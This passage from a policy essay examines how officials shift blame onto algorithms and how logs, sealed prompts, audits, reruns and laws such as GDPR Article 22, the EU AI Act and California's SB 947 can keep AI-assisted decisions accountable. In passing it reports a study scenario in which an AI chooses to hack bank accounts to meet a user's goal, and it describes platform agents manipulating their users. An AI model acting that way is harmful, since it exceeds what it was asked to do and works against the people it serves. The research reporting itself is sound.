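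Air Canada tried a similar excuse. In 2022 its website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused the refund. Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called the argument remarkable, and in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay about C$812. As in the humanities grants case, the law treated the machine as something its user had chosen to use.

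All three excuses drew ridicule or failed, but that doesn't show that such excuses usually fail. When people accept that the computer got it wrong, there is no scandal or ruling to remember. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose in advance which cases people will judge.

### Blaming a judge who followed an algorithm

The most direct test comes from Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. They asked Americans to read about a judge sentencing a man for repeated drunk driving. In every version, the judge gave him probation and he went on to kill a pedestrian while driving drunk. The researchers varied only the advice given to the judge. The judge received no advice in one version. In the other six, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both recommended either probation, which the judge followed, or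 prison, which the judge rejected.

If officials can deflect blame onto algorithms, people should blame the judge less for following one and more for overruling one. The researchers registered both predictions in advance, then pooled two samples, one of 923 people who had passed attention checks and another of 1,842.

People blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm had given advice than when the judge had none, by about 9 per cent of the scale if the judge followed the advice and about 6 per cent if the judge overruled it. The probation officer's advice had much the same effect as the algorithm's. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. The advice also made no difference to whether they would vote for the judge.

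In March 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,423 new participants and only three versions: no advice, following the algorithm and overruling it. Blame again rose slightly both when the algorithm was followed and when it was overruled, but by too little to rule out chance. With about 470 people per version, the study would almost certainly have detected another rise of 9 per cent, but it could easily have missed a change of 3 per cent in either direction. Together, the two studies are good evidence against a large protective effect and weaker evidence against a small one.

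The second study also examined why people might blame a judge who follows an algorithm. Participants who thought the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgement assigned more blame, and one pointed out that judges "hold the office". The researchers warn that this part of the analysis is fragile. When the judge overruled the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those who trusted them least. Officials who overrule a system may therefore face the most blame from people who trust experts.

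Participants learned that the judge had received advice and made the decision, but they never heard the judge blame the algorithm. The experiment therefore tests only whether using an algorithm protects an official, whereas agency laundering also depends on what the official says afterwards.

### Evidence from China, the Netherlands and Germany

In China, using AI seems to protect officials from blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, gave 1,098 citizens descriptions of administrative errors. The citizens blamed the authorities less when AI had made or helped make the decision than when humans had decided alone. Information about how deserving the victims were increased the blame, so an agency that makes an error has a reason to steer discussion away from the people harmed and toward the software.

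The Dutch result is closer to the American one. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands to judge discrimination by a public body. Respondents held the body equally responsible whether an algorithm or a human had discriminated, but more responsible for an algorithm built in-house than for one obtained from outside. A public body may therefore avoid some blame by hiring a contractor, even though it chooses the contractor and decides what the software is for.

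Both of those experiments used descriptions of events, whereas *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) put real money at stake. At a German university, 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles. They then chose whether to let their own answers decide another participant's bonus or to use a substitute's answers. The substitute was a human for some participants and, for others, a machine that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Each participant could then raise or cut the pay of the person who had made this choice for them by up to €4.

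After a failure, people in the machine group gave an average of €1.30 to someone who had relied on the machine and €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own answers. In the human group the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

The evidence for that contrast is thin. The benefit of delegating was €0.44 in the machine group and €0.10 in the human group, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. People in the machine group also gave slightly more to those who had relied on the machine successfully, so they may simply have approved of using it. If there was an effect, participants didn't exploit it. About 56 per cent delegated to the machine and 46 per cent to a human, a difference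 that could also be due to chance.

### Dividing blame between people and AI

More recent experiments measure how people assign blame when a person and an AI system work together. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 participants. In most versions, a bank employee and a partner had processed loans, and the bank later found a serious error but didn't know which of them had caused it. Participants used a slider to divide 100 points of responsibility between the two. Observers gave the employee 51 to 55 points when the partner was human and about 65 when it was an AI system.

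People even held themselves more responsible when they worked with AI. In the first study, participants who imagined being the employee assigned themselves 48 points of the responsibility when they worked with AI, compared with 41 when they had a human colleague. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI as less free to choose what it does. Elish's idea would predict the same result for a clerk who works with a ministry's software. However, the slider had only two ends, so when the colleague was AI, the employee was the only human to blame. Participants could not assign responsibility to the manager who had paired the employee with the system or to the company that had sold it.

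Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants to rate separately the blame of everyone involved in a story where an AI system hacks into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. An official could therefore attract less blame by giving an AI system a respectable goal and letting it choose the method.

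Blame for the user fell further when the story included the developer, who had skipped safety tests, but blame for the AI hardly changed. Blame for the user also fell, from 50 to 28, when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user had done the same thing in both versions. A minister could exploit this by describing a system as a chain of models, databases and contractors, and that description might be true.

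If the law does not allow people to blame an AI, the blame does not necessarily go to the company behind it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, and to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks, 69 gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

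Three jurors had started with identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript, but redistributed the AI's 15 per cent in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The third juror assigned the company a smaller share of the blame, even though the AI's share could now be added to the company's. Under rules that reduce damages by the victim's own share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 could recover $90,000 under the first juror's division of blame but only $75,000 under the third's.

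How often people shift blame from the company to the user or the victim depends on how the AI's share should be reassigned. If the company should take all of it, the user or the victim wrongly received some in 73 per cent of the judgments that had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, they received too much in 27 per cent. The proportional standard is the fairer test of whether people go out of their way to spare the company, so most of the apparent shift may just be people scaling up their earlier answers.

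Explaining a machine's decisions could also lead people to blame the wrong party. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system that explains its decisions looks more like someone who can be at fault, and that its explanations can make the people it judges seem to be in control. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with £3,000 more in savings. This makes the refusal sound like her own doing, though the bank chose the threshold and she may have no way to save that much. The argument is philosophical, and the paper does not test how applicants or the public react to such explanations.

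### What officials seem to expect

Even if the public doesn't excuse officials who follow algorithms, officials may believe that it does. The best evidence comes from bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges decide whether an arrested person must pay money to leave jail before trial. Before 2011, a simple points system already rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the scores the same but added a recommendation that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants.

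*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate two explanations of why judges follow algorithms. If judges want only information about the defendant, the recommendation should have made no difference, because they could already see the risk level. If they also worry about blame, the recommendation should have made them more lenient, because a judge who releases someone on the state's advice has an excuse if the release goes wrong.

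An invented example illustrates the second explanation. Suppose a judge rates the harm of jailing a defendant at 10, and money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping this one in jail. Requiring bail then has an expected harm of 5. If she rates the harm of being criticised for a bad release at 25, she will release the defendant without payment only if the risk of trouble is below 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 25 = 5. If the recommendation halves the harm from criticism to 12.5, she will accept a risk of up to 40 per cent, even though her opinion of the defendant has not changed.

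Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the law. Decisions not to require money rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels, which the law now required them to consider. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk.

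This shows that judges respond to recommendations, but not that they fear blame. They may have followed this one because the legislature had put it into law, or because overriding it meant giving a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright's direct evidence on fear is anecdotal, such as a school therapist's remark that it would be hard to let someone go after a computer had rated them high risk. The abstract on the website of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, where Albright works, says more cautiously that the results fit a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

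*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, makes fear of blame a more plausible explanation. It finds that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in how many defendants broke the rules. New information about risk presumably doesn't explain such a brief change. But the judges may have wanted to look tough, and might have detained the same people without an algorithm.

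The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on the number of people in jail, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the scores' recommendations. The finding on jail numbers is compatible with Albright's result if many of the people whom judges released without payment would otherwise have paid and gone home.

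The judges' expectations could be mistaken, or they could have a different audience in mind than Ozer's survey respondents. A judge may care less about average voters than about a rival's campaign advertisement or a newspaper looking for someone to blame. A headline saying that a judge ignored a warning would draw more attention than one saying the judge followed the guidelines.

Whoever writes the recommendation gains power. About 90 per cent of Kentucky's defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges had previously released only 32 per cent of all defendants without money bail. The state chose to recommend leniency for scores below 14, when a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. This changed many decisions without altering the formula or taking away any judge's right to decide. Kentucky's legislature did this openly and in favour of defendants. An official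 who controls a ministry's risk system could change the cutoff quietly, and nervous colleagues might follow the recommendation to protect themselves.

### Why the findings differ

The Chinese result differs from the others, but the country may not be the reason. Tao and colleagues studied administrative errors, while the Dutch experiment was about discrimination and the American one about a death, so the type of harm changed along with the country. People may forgive a computer for losing a form more readily than for treating ethnic groups differently. Some Chinese participants may also have been reluctant to criticise the authorities and welcomed the chance to blame something else. Only an experiment that used the same story in several countries could separate these explanations.

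Who chose the tool probably matters too. The judge in the American experiment received advice from an algorithm, and readers had no reason to think the judge had picked it or could adjust it. The Dutch participants were harsher on a body that had built its own algorithm. If people generally judge this way, blaming a system helps officials most when someone else seems to have imposed it on them. That is also when they have the most to lose if a leaked email shows that they set the threshold themselves.

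Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask about blame. The loan team's slider divides blame between the AI and the employee, so blaming one more means blaming the other less. With separate ratings, as in the study of the judge, people can blame the machine and still blame the human just as much. A politician who says the algorithm was at fault may therefore convince everyone and still be blamed just as much.

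These stories differ from a real scandal most in how people learn who did what. Participants are told within a minute by a narrator with nothing to hide, while the public usually finds out over years from people who have a great deal to hide. An excuse can work even if nobody believes it in the end, as long as it delays the questions for long enough. Australians waited eight years for a full account of Robodebt, and by then many of the officials involved had moved on.

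A decisive study would therefore vary the excuse as well as the use of the machine. Researchers could work with a public agency that has wrongly refused people a small benefit, and randomly vary the apology it sends, as long as every version is true and everyone gets the money. One letter might say that an official made the decision, another that software recommended it and an official agreed, and a third that software made it under rules the agency had chosen. Some recipients would also learn who had picked the software and set its threshold. The researchers would measure, on separate scales, how much people blamed the official, the agency's head, the supplier and the software. They would also record whether people complained or demanded that someone resign, and ask again six months later.

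The study would need roughly 1,800 people per letter to detect a change of 3 per cent of the scale, if their answers varied as much as those in Ozer's surveys. Researchers would also need to ask the agency's officials beforehand how much blame they expected after each letter, then check whether the officials relied on the software less after seeing the results. Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*, are investigating part of this by asking German and Swiss municipal officials whether they would hand decisions to AI when they expect a public backlash. They were still collecting answers when they presented the project in April 2026.

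## Rules and procedures that limit the intermediary

An apology comes too late for someone who has already lost a home or a throne. A community can instead arrange the consultation so that no intermediary is able to distort it. Athens did this in 352/1 BC, when it asked Delphi whether to rent out the disputed sacred land on its border with Megara. The decree, which survives on a marble slab, laid down these steps:

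1. The secretary of the council writes the two alternatives, renting out the land or leaving it uncultivated, on two identical pieces of tin.
2. In front of the assembly, the chairman rolls up both pieces, ties them with wool and shakes them in a bronze jar.
3. He draws them out one at a time, putting the first into a gold jar and the second into a silver one. Officials seal both jars, any citizen who wishes adds his own seal, and the treasurers take the jars up to the Acropolis.
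4. Three elected envoys go to Delphi and ask only whether Athens should follow the writing in the gold jar or the silver one.
5. When the envoys return, officials open the jars and read the writing to the assembly.

Nobody in Athens or Delphi knew which alternative was in which jar, so neither a bribed priestess nor an envoy who misreported her reply could deliberately favor one side. Even a priestess who always said "gold" would have done no harm, because the shaking had settled at random which alternative was in the gold jar. The jars therefore protected the answer and the report of it, but not the question, which the assembly had already reduced to two choices.

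The same secrecy took human judgement out of the answer, so unless Apollo knew what was in the jars, Athens had in effect tossed a coin. That suits a dispute in which people mainly want a verdict that neither side controls, but it is a bad way to choose a builder. An AI system that ranks bids, unlike the oracle, has to be shown what they contain. A ministry can still copy part of the Athenian procedure by removing the firms' names and shuffling the bids, which makes it harder for an official to favour a friend through the system's instructions. This will not always work, because a bid that lists past projects may identify the firm.

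### The golden urn

A lottery that China's Qing dynasty imposed on Tibetan Buddhists looks similar but had a different effect. Tibetan Buddhists believe that certain lamas are reborn after death, and a child whom the authorities recognise as the rebirth inherits the lama's position and often great wealth. Oracles and senior lamas used to identify the child. In 1792, after an army from Nepal had invaded Tibet, the Qianlong emperor decided that this process was corrupt. *Between Patron and Priest* (Oidtmann 2014) shows this from records in Manchu, the dynasty's own language. The emperor complained that the Dalai Lama and two other leading lamas all came from one family, which was an exaggeration. As a remedy, he copied a lottery that Chinese officials had used since 1594 to assign government posts. The candidates' names would be written on lots, and one lot drawn from a golden urn.

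The first draw took place in Beijing on 10 May 1793, to replace a child whom the Dalai Lama had already confirmed. The child was the son of a Mongol khan. The steward of the dead lama's estate had given presents to both the Dalai Lama and an oracle. The oracle's assistant, who spoke only because he feared torture, denied that the steward had asked for a particular result. The emperor still treated the presents as bribes and had three new candidates found. Lamas recited prayers and Qing officials drew the lot, which became the usual practice.

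The urn protected the choice among the candidates from bribed oracles and ambitious families, but it gave the emperor's officials control over who could be a candidate, who handled the lots and who drew. In the winter of 1796–97 they used that control to cheat. Monks from Labrang, a large monastery in north-eastern Tibet, were looking for the rebirth of their leading lama. Their steward was openly promoting the first of three candidates, the son of a local headman. Qianlong, who had formally abdicated but still ruled, secretly ordered his representatives in Lhasa to make sure this boy lost. One of them planned to place the lots in the urn in a known order, and the other to draw only from the second and third. They also invited a respected nephew of the dead lama to watch, and planned to make him the winner's tutor so that he would vouch for the result. The emperor wrote on their plan, "Good!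 Do not divulge this to anyone!" Meanwhile he was telling the steward that only the Buddha could settle the matter, not human guesses.

Checking all three lots after the draw would not have exposed the rigging, because all three names were there. The result didn't reveal it either, since a fair draw would also have excluded the headman's son two times in three. Shaking the urn in public, as the Athenians shook their jar, would have defeated the plan, and so would letting a monk from Labrang draw the lot. Oidtmann suggests that the emperor may have thought he was removing a false candidate, not rigging a sacred ritual. That may be true, but anyone who controls a lottery and is sure of the right answer could defend rigging it in the same way.

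The case appears to have been exceptional, according to *Forging the Golden Urn*, Lawson's (2019) review of the book that grew out of Oidtmann's research. Historians know of it because the officials wrote down their plan, and a spoken order might have left no trace. The emperor's control was also limited, since Tibetans kept consulting the oracles he had tried to exclude.

Influential lamas defended the urn lottery, and it became fairly routine within a decade. The Chinese government revived it in 1995, after the Dalai Lama had named a child as the new Panchen Lama, Tibet's second most prominent lama. In the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A*, Oidtmann says that Tibetans deride the revived urn. A lottery is hard to accept as neutral when one side introduces it to replace an existing answer it dislikes.

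### Access for rivals and citizens

An intermediary who controls an AI system has less power if the people he deals with have one too. In the gatekeeper model, a second source slightly worse than the oracle cut the share of answers the intermediary could safely reverse by five-sixths. This supports giving opposition parties, courts and legislatures systems as capable as those ministers use, at the same time as ministers get them. If a company lets a finance ministry try a new AI model three months early, it could give the parliament's budget office the same early access. If the concern is that the model can break into computers, the company could limit that ability to a few security teams and still share the rest.

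Equal access to a model achieves little without equal access to the underlying records. An opposition party with an excellent model cannot check a forecast if the treasury keeps the tax data to itself. It also helps if rivals do not all use the same company's model, because anyone who alters that model will mislead them all.

Individual citizens could have AI systems of their own. AI agents carry out tasks such as shopping or answering email with little supervision. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that large technology companies will control most agents by default and run them for the companies' benefit. Such a "platform agent" might steer its user towards firms that pay for this, and could manipulate her more precisely than an advertisement because it would know her as well as a close friend does. An "agent advocate" would act only for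 its user and run on her own computer or in private encrypted storage that she controls.

Kapoor and colleagues classify intermediaries by whether they represent one side or go between two, whose interests they serve, and how far they determine what the two sides can do. A lawyer represents one side, while a shopping website goes between buyers and sellers, serves its own interests, and decides which sellers a buyer sees. They propose replacing the go-between with a representative for each side. This would require public access to computing power and to good models that the platforms do not own, open technical standards so that agents can work with any website, and competition rules that stop the platforms from shutting out rival agents.

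The paper is about commerce, but the idea also suits a dispute with a government. In Robodebt, a welfare recipient's agent could have found her old payslips, noticed that the agency had averaged her yearly income, and drafted an appeal in an evening. This would have partly corrected the imbalance between an agency with software and recipients with paper records. But the agency might respond to a flood of appeals by automating its replies. And if someone else can secretly reconfigure the user's agent, it becomes another AI authority, one she has even more reason to trust.

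### Prompts, logs and reruns

To keep either side from tilting the question, both have to agree on it before either knows what the answer will be. A prosecutor who designs his own test can still tilt it even if he publishes it. For the road contract, the ministry and the interested firms could agree on the prompt, the model, the number of runs and how to combine the results before anyone submits a bid. An official who wanted to help a friend could still try out prompts at home on his own chatbot, but he would not have the bids until the wording was fixed.

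Firms that know the exact prompt may tailor their bids to it. The ministry could reduce this risk by agreeing with firms only on the criteria and having an outside auditor write the prompt and keep it sealed until bidding closes.

The system also has to record every request automatically, including those an official abandons, or he can repeat the question until he gets a convenient answer. The supplier of a model usually charges by use, so an auditor can compare its invoices with the log. To guard against later editing, the ministry could publish a hash of the log every evening. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing one letter of the file almost certainly produces a different hash. Anyone who later obtained the log could recalculate the hash and see whether the log had changed. The hash would not reveal requests that never entered the log.

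Someone who loses should be able to rerun the test, but she needs to know how much the answers normally vary. Suppose a model prefers firm A to firm B in 70 per cent of runs. If firm B repeats the test once, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning even though nobody has cheated, so the ministry would be right to ignore that result. If the agreed rule is to take the majority of 21 runs, firm A will win about 97 per cent of the time, and a different majority on the rerun would be a good reason to investigate.

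Running the same prompt on models from several companies can expose a flaw in one of them. If the models agree, that is weaker evidence than it seems, since they may have learned the same mistake from similar text. An official learns more when they disagree, because she then knows which files to read herself.

### Recording and auditing the source

A rerun is possible only if the old system still exists. AI companies often withdraw older models, so when a claimant appeals two years after a decision, nobody may be able to rerun it. A ministry can avoid this by storing a copy of an open-weight model, or by paying the supplier to preserve the version it used. The ministry also has to keep the standing instructions, retrieved documents and filter settings from the day of the decision.

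An outside auditor can then check that the recorded system is the one that made the decisions. The auditor should choose cases at random from live decisions and without warning, so that officials cannot prepare a compliant version for inspection. An auditor that answers to the legislature has less reason to be lenient than a firm that the ministry picks and pays, which will want the next contract. Auditors also need the right to publish their own conclusions. Otherwise a department can cite their work in support of a step they never assessed, as Australia's aged care department did.

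These measures cost money, and not every decision warrants them. A town that uses a chatbot to draft its newsletter does not need a sealed prompt. The full procedure is most justified when a decision is hard to reverse or when the people making it stand to gain from it.

### The right to challenge a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

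A rule limited to "solely" automated decisions seems to let an organisation avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency explained its method only in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how the score worked.

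The ruling is based on real authority rather than formal authority. By the same reasoning, a benefits office that nearly always adopts a contractor's fraud score could not avoid Article 22 by arguing that an official signs the letters. Someone still has to show how heavily the office relies on the score, which is difficult without the office's records. The GDPR also protects only human beings, so a building company that loses a tender cannot use it.

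A second ruling, on 27 February 2025, dealt with what people can find out about automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it has to show that part to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

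This gives her something to appeal against, which the people Michigan's fraud system accused did not have. An explanation of what would have changed the result can still make the refusal sound like her own doing, as in the example of the bank and the missing savings. She could test an explanation much better if she could rerun the decision, but the court did not give her the means to do so.

### Delayed duties in Europe

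The EU's AI Act puts duties on organisations before anyone complains. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or a public benefit. These systems must record events automatically. Organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months and assign oversight to competent people who have the authority to reject an output. Public bodies must also assess how a system will affect people's rights before they start using it.

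Six months is short, given that people had to provide information under Robodebt about jobs they had left years earlier, and subpostmasters needed Horizon's fault records a decade after the events. The list of high-risk uses also leaves out ordinary public procurement, so these duties would normally not apply to a system that ranked bids for a road contract.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before. According to the law firm Cooley, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that organisations needed to show compliance were not ready. Other parts of the Act kept their dates, including the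 duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.

Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied to systems already on the market when the duties began, so new ones probably have to comply from December 2027. Even on this reading, a ministry that installs a benefits system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply. This gives governments a reason to buy early, and the systems that decide on people's benefits may be among the last to have to comply.

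A supplier can also argue that its system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Sorting files can sound like such a task, but the Tang eunuchs gained their power by doing it. The European Commission wanted to let suppliers that claim this exemption skip the public register, but the Parliament and the member states refused, so journalists and campaigners will at least be able to see who has claimed it.

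### California's law on automated dismissals

California has gone further on automated decisions at work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill on them in October 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even innocuous tools. He signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

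Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the output, and the employer may not use any output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds misleading. The employee must receive a separate written notice in plain language and can ask for a description of the personal data the system used. The law covers public and private employers but does not apply to hiring.

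Its most useful provision shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The subpostmasters, by contrast, had to disprove figures from a computer they could not inspect.

However, the law lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a faulty scanner makes a warehouse worker look slow, and the software recommends dismissing her. A supervisor who checks the scanner's records will find that they match the recommendation. To catch the mistake, he would have to watch her work or test the scanner, which the law permits but does not require.

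Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final law, and workers get a description of the data instead of a copy. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that unlawfully dismissed 200 people would owe $100,000, though a court could add punitive damages. A large company might accept that cost, so the law's effect depends heavily on how many cases the Labor Commissioner has the staff to pursue.

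### Whether a human reviewer helps

Article 22, the AI Act and SB 947 all rely on a person to check the machine's output. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and official documents that took this approach. Green found that most research suggests people cannot do this reliably, partly because they defer too much to the output. An unreliable check can still make a bad system look safe, so a government can adopt a system that the public would otherwise have rejected. When the system goes wrong, the reviewer becomes the moral crumple zone, the person whom the agency and its supplier can blame.

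Green would let agencies use algorithms with human oversight, but only after justifying each system in two stages. The agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. It would then publish this document, and could use the system only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved it. Australia's aged care department would have had trouble passing this test, because it removed the assessors' override without evidence that the system worked well enough alone.

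Approval before adoption has weaknesses. A legislature that the government controls may approve anything, and officials can leave inconvenient advice out of the document, as they did when Robodebt went to cabinet. An official may also be able to change an approved system in a minute by editing its instructions, so Green's procedure needs a rule about which changes require a new approval.

Defenders of human review can reply that most of the reviewers in such research had little time, information or power, and that better conditions would produce better results. Suppose, for example, that a system refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 100 of them wrongly. A careful reviewer finds 60 of the 100 mistakes but also wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the 900 correct refusals, which is 45, so she reduces the total number of errors by 15. A rushed reviewer who finds only 20 of the mistakes and also overturns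 45 correct refusals increases the total by 25.

Now suppose a reviewer looks only at cases that claimants dispute. If 80 of the people whom the system wrongly refused complain, along with 120 of the others, there are 200 files to read instead of 1,000:

| | Mistakes corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, all 1,000 files | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Rushed reviewer, all 1,000 files | 20 | 45 | −25 |
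| Careful reviewer, 200 disputed files | 48 | 6 | 42 |
| Rushed reviewer, 200 disputed files | 16 | 6 | 10 |

Even the rushed reviewer now does some good, because the claimants have already picked out most of the mistakes. The agency can also spend five times as long on each file. But twenty people whom the system wrongly refused never complain, and they may need help most. So the agency would still need to check a random sample of undisputed cases and give everyone reasons they can understand.

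Recent evidence gives Green's critics only limited support. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 on an experiment in which 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. They were experienced and free to reject the advice, but they were not told which system they had, and many said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The result shows that experience and the power to override are not enough, but it leaves open what reviewers could do with clear instructions, evidence about the system's known errors and a reason to look for them.

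An agency can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security systems sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. A benefits agency could likewise slip files with known mistakes into its reviewers' work, and correct them before they affected anyone. If reviewers missed 45 out of 50, the agency could no longer reassure the public just by saying that a human checks every decision. It would need to give reviewers more time, change what they see or stop using the system. Reviewers could also write down a provisional answer before seeing the machine's, which takes longer but leaves a record of how often they changed their answers afterward.

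Most of the measures for challenging a system's answer work better together. A log makes a right to an explanation more useful, and the log itself is more useful if the claimant can rerun the decision or has an agent that can read it for her. Courts and officials can also remove particular obstacles. Examples include the proposed reform of Britain's presumption that computers work properly and the new route for correcting aged care assessments.

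### When the government controls the checks

All of these remedies need someone outside the ministry who can refuse to cooperate with it. A government that appoints the auditors, promotes the judges and runs the computers that hold the logs can follow every procedure and still get the answers it wants. The rigged draw for Labrang's lama had written rules, prayers and respected witnesses, but it had no one with both the power and a reason to shake the urn.

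Security exemptions make such control easier. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 947 exempts some uses that federal defence contracts require. There are good reasons to keep some military systems secret, but a government can also try to classify a system as a security matter to avoid scrutiny. Some contracts of AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, were already state secrets.

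A government that expects to lose an election some day has a selfish reason to accept limits, because its opponents will inherit the system. That reason disappears if ministers plan never to lose, so the best time to adopt these rules is while nobody knows who will be in power in ten years. If newspapers, opposition parties and a foreign university all store the daily hash of a ministry's log, officials cannot secretly rewrite the log later. The hash would let a claimant prove that someone had altered the record of her case, but she would still need an order from a judge whom the government could dismiss, and the government's own police would have to enforce it.
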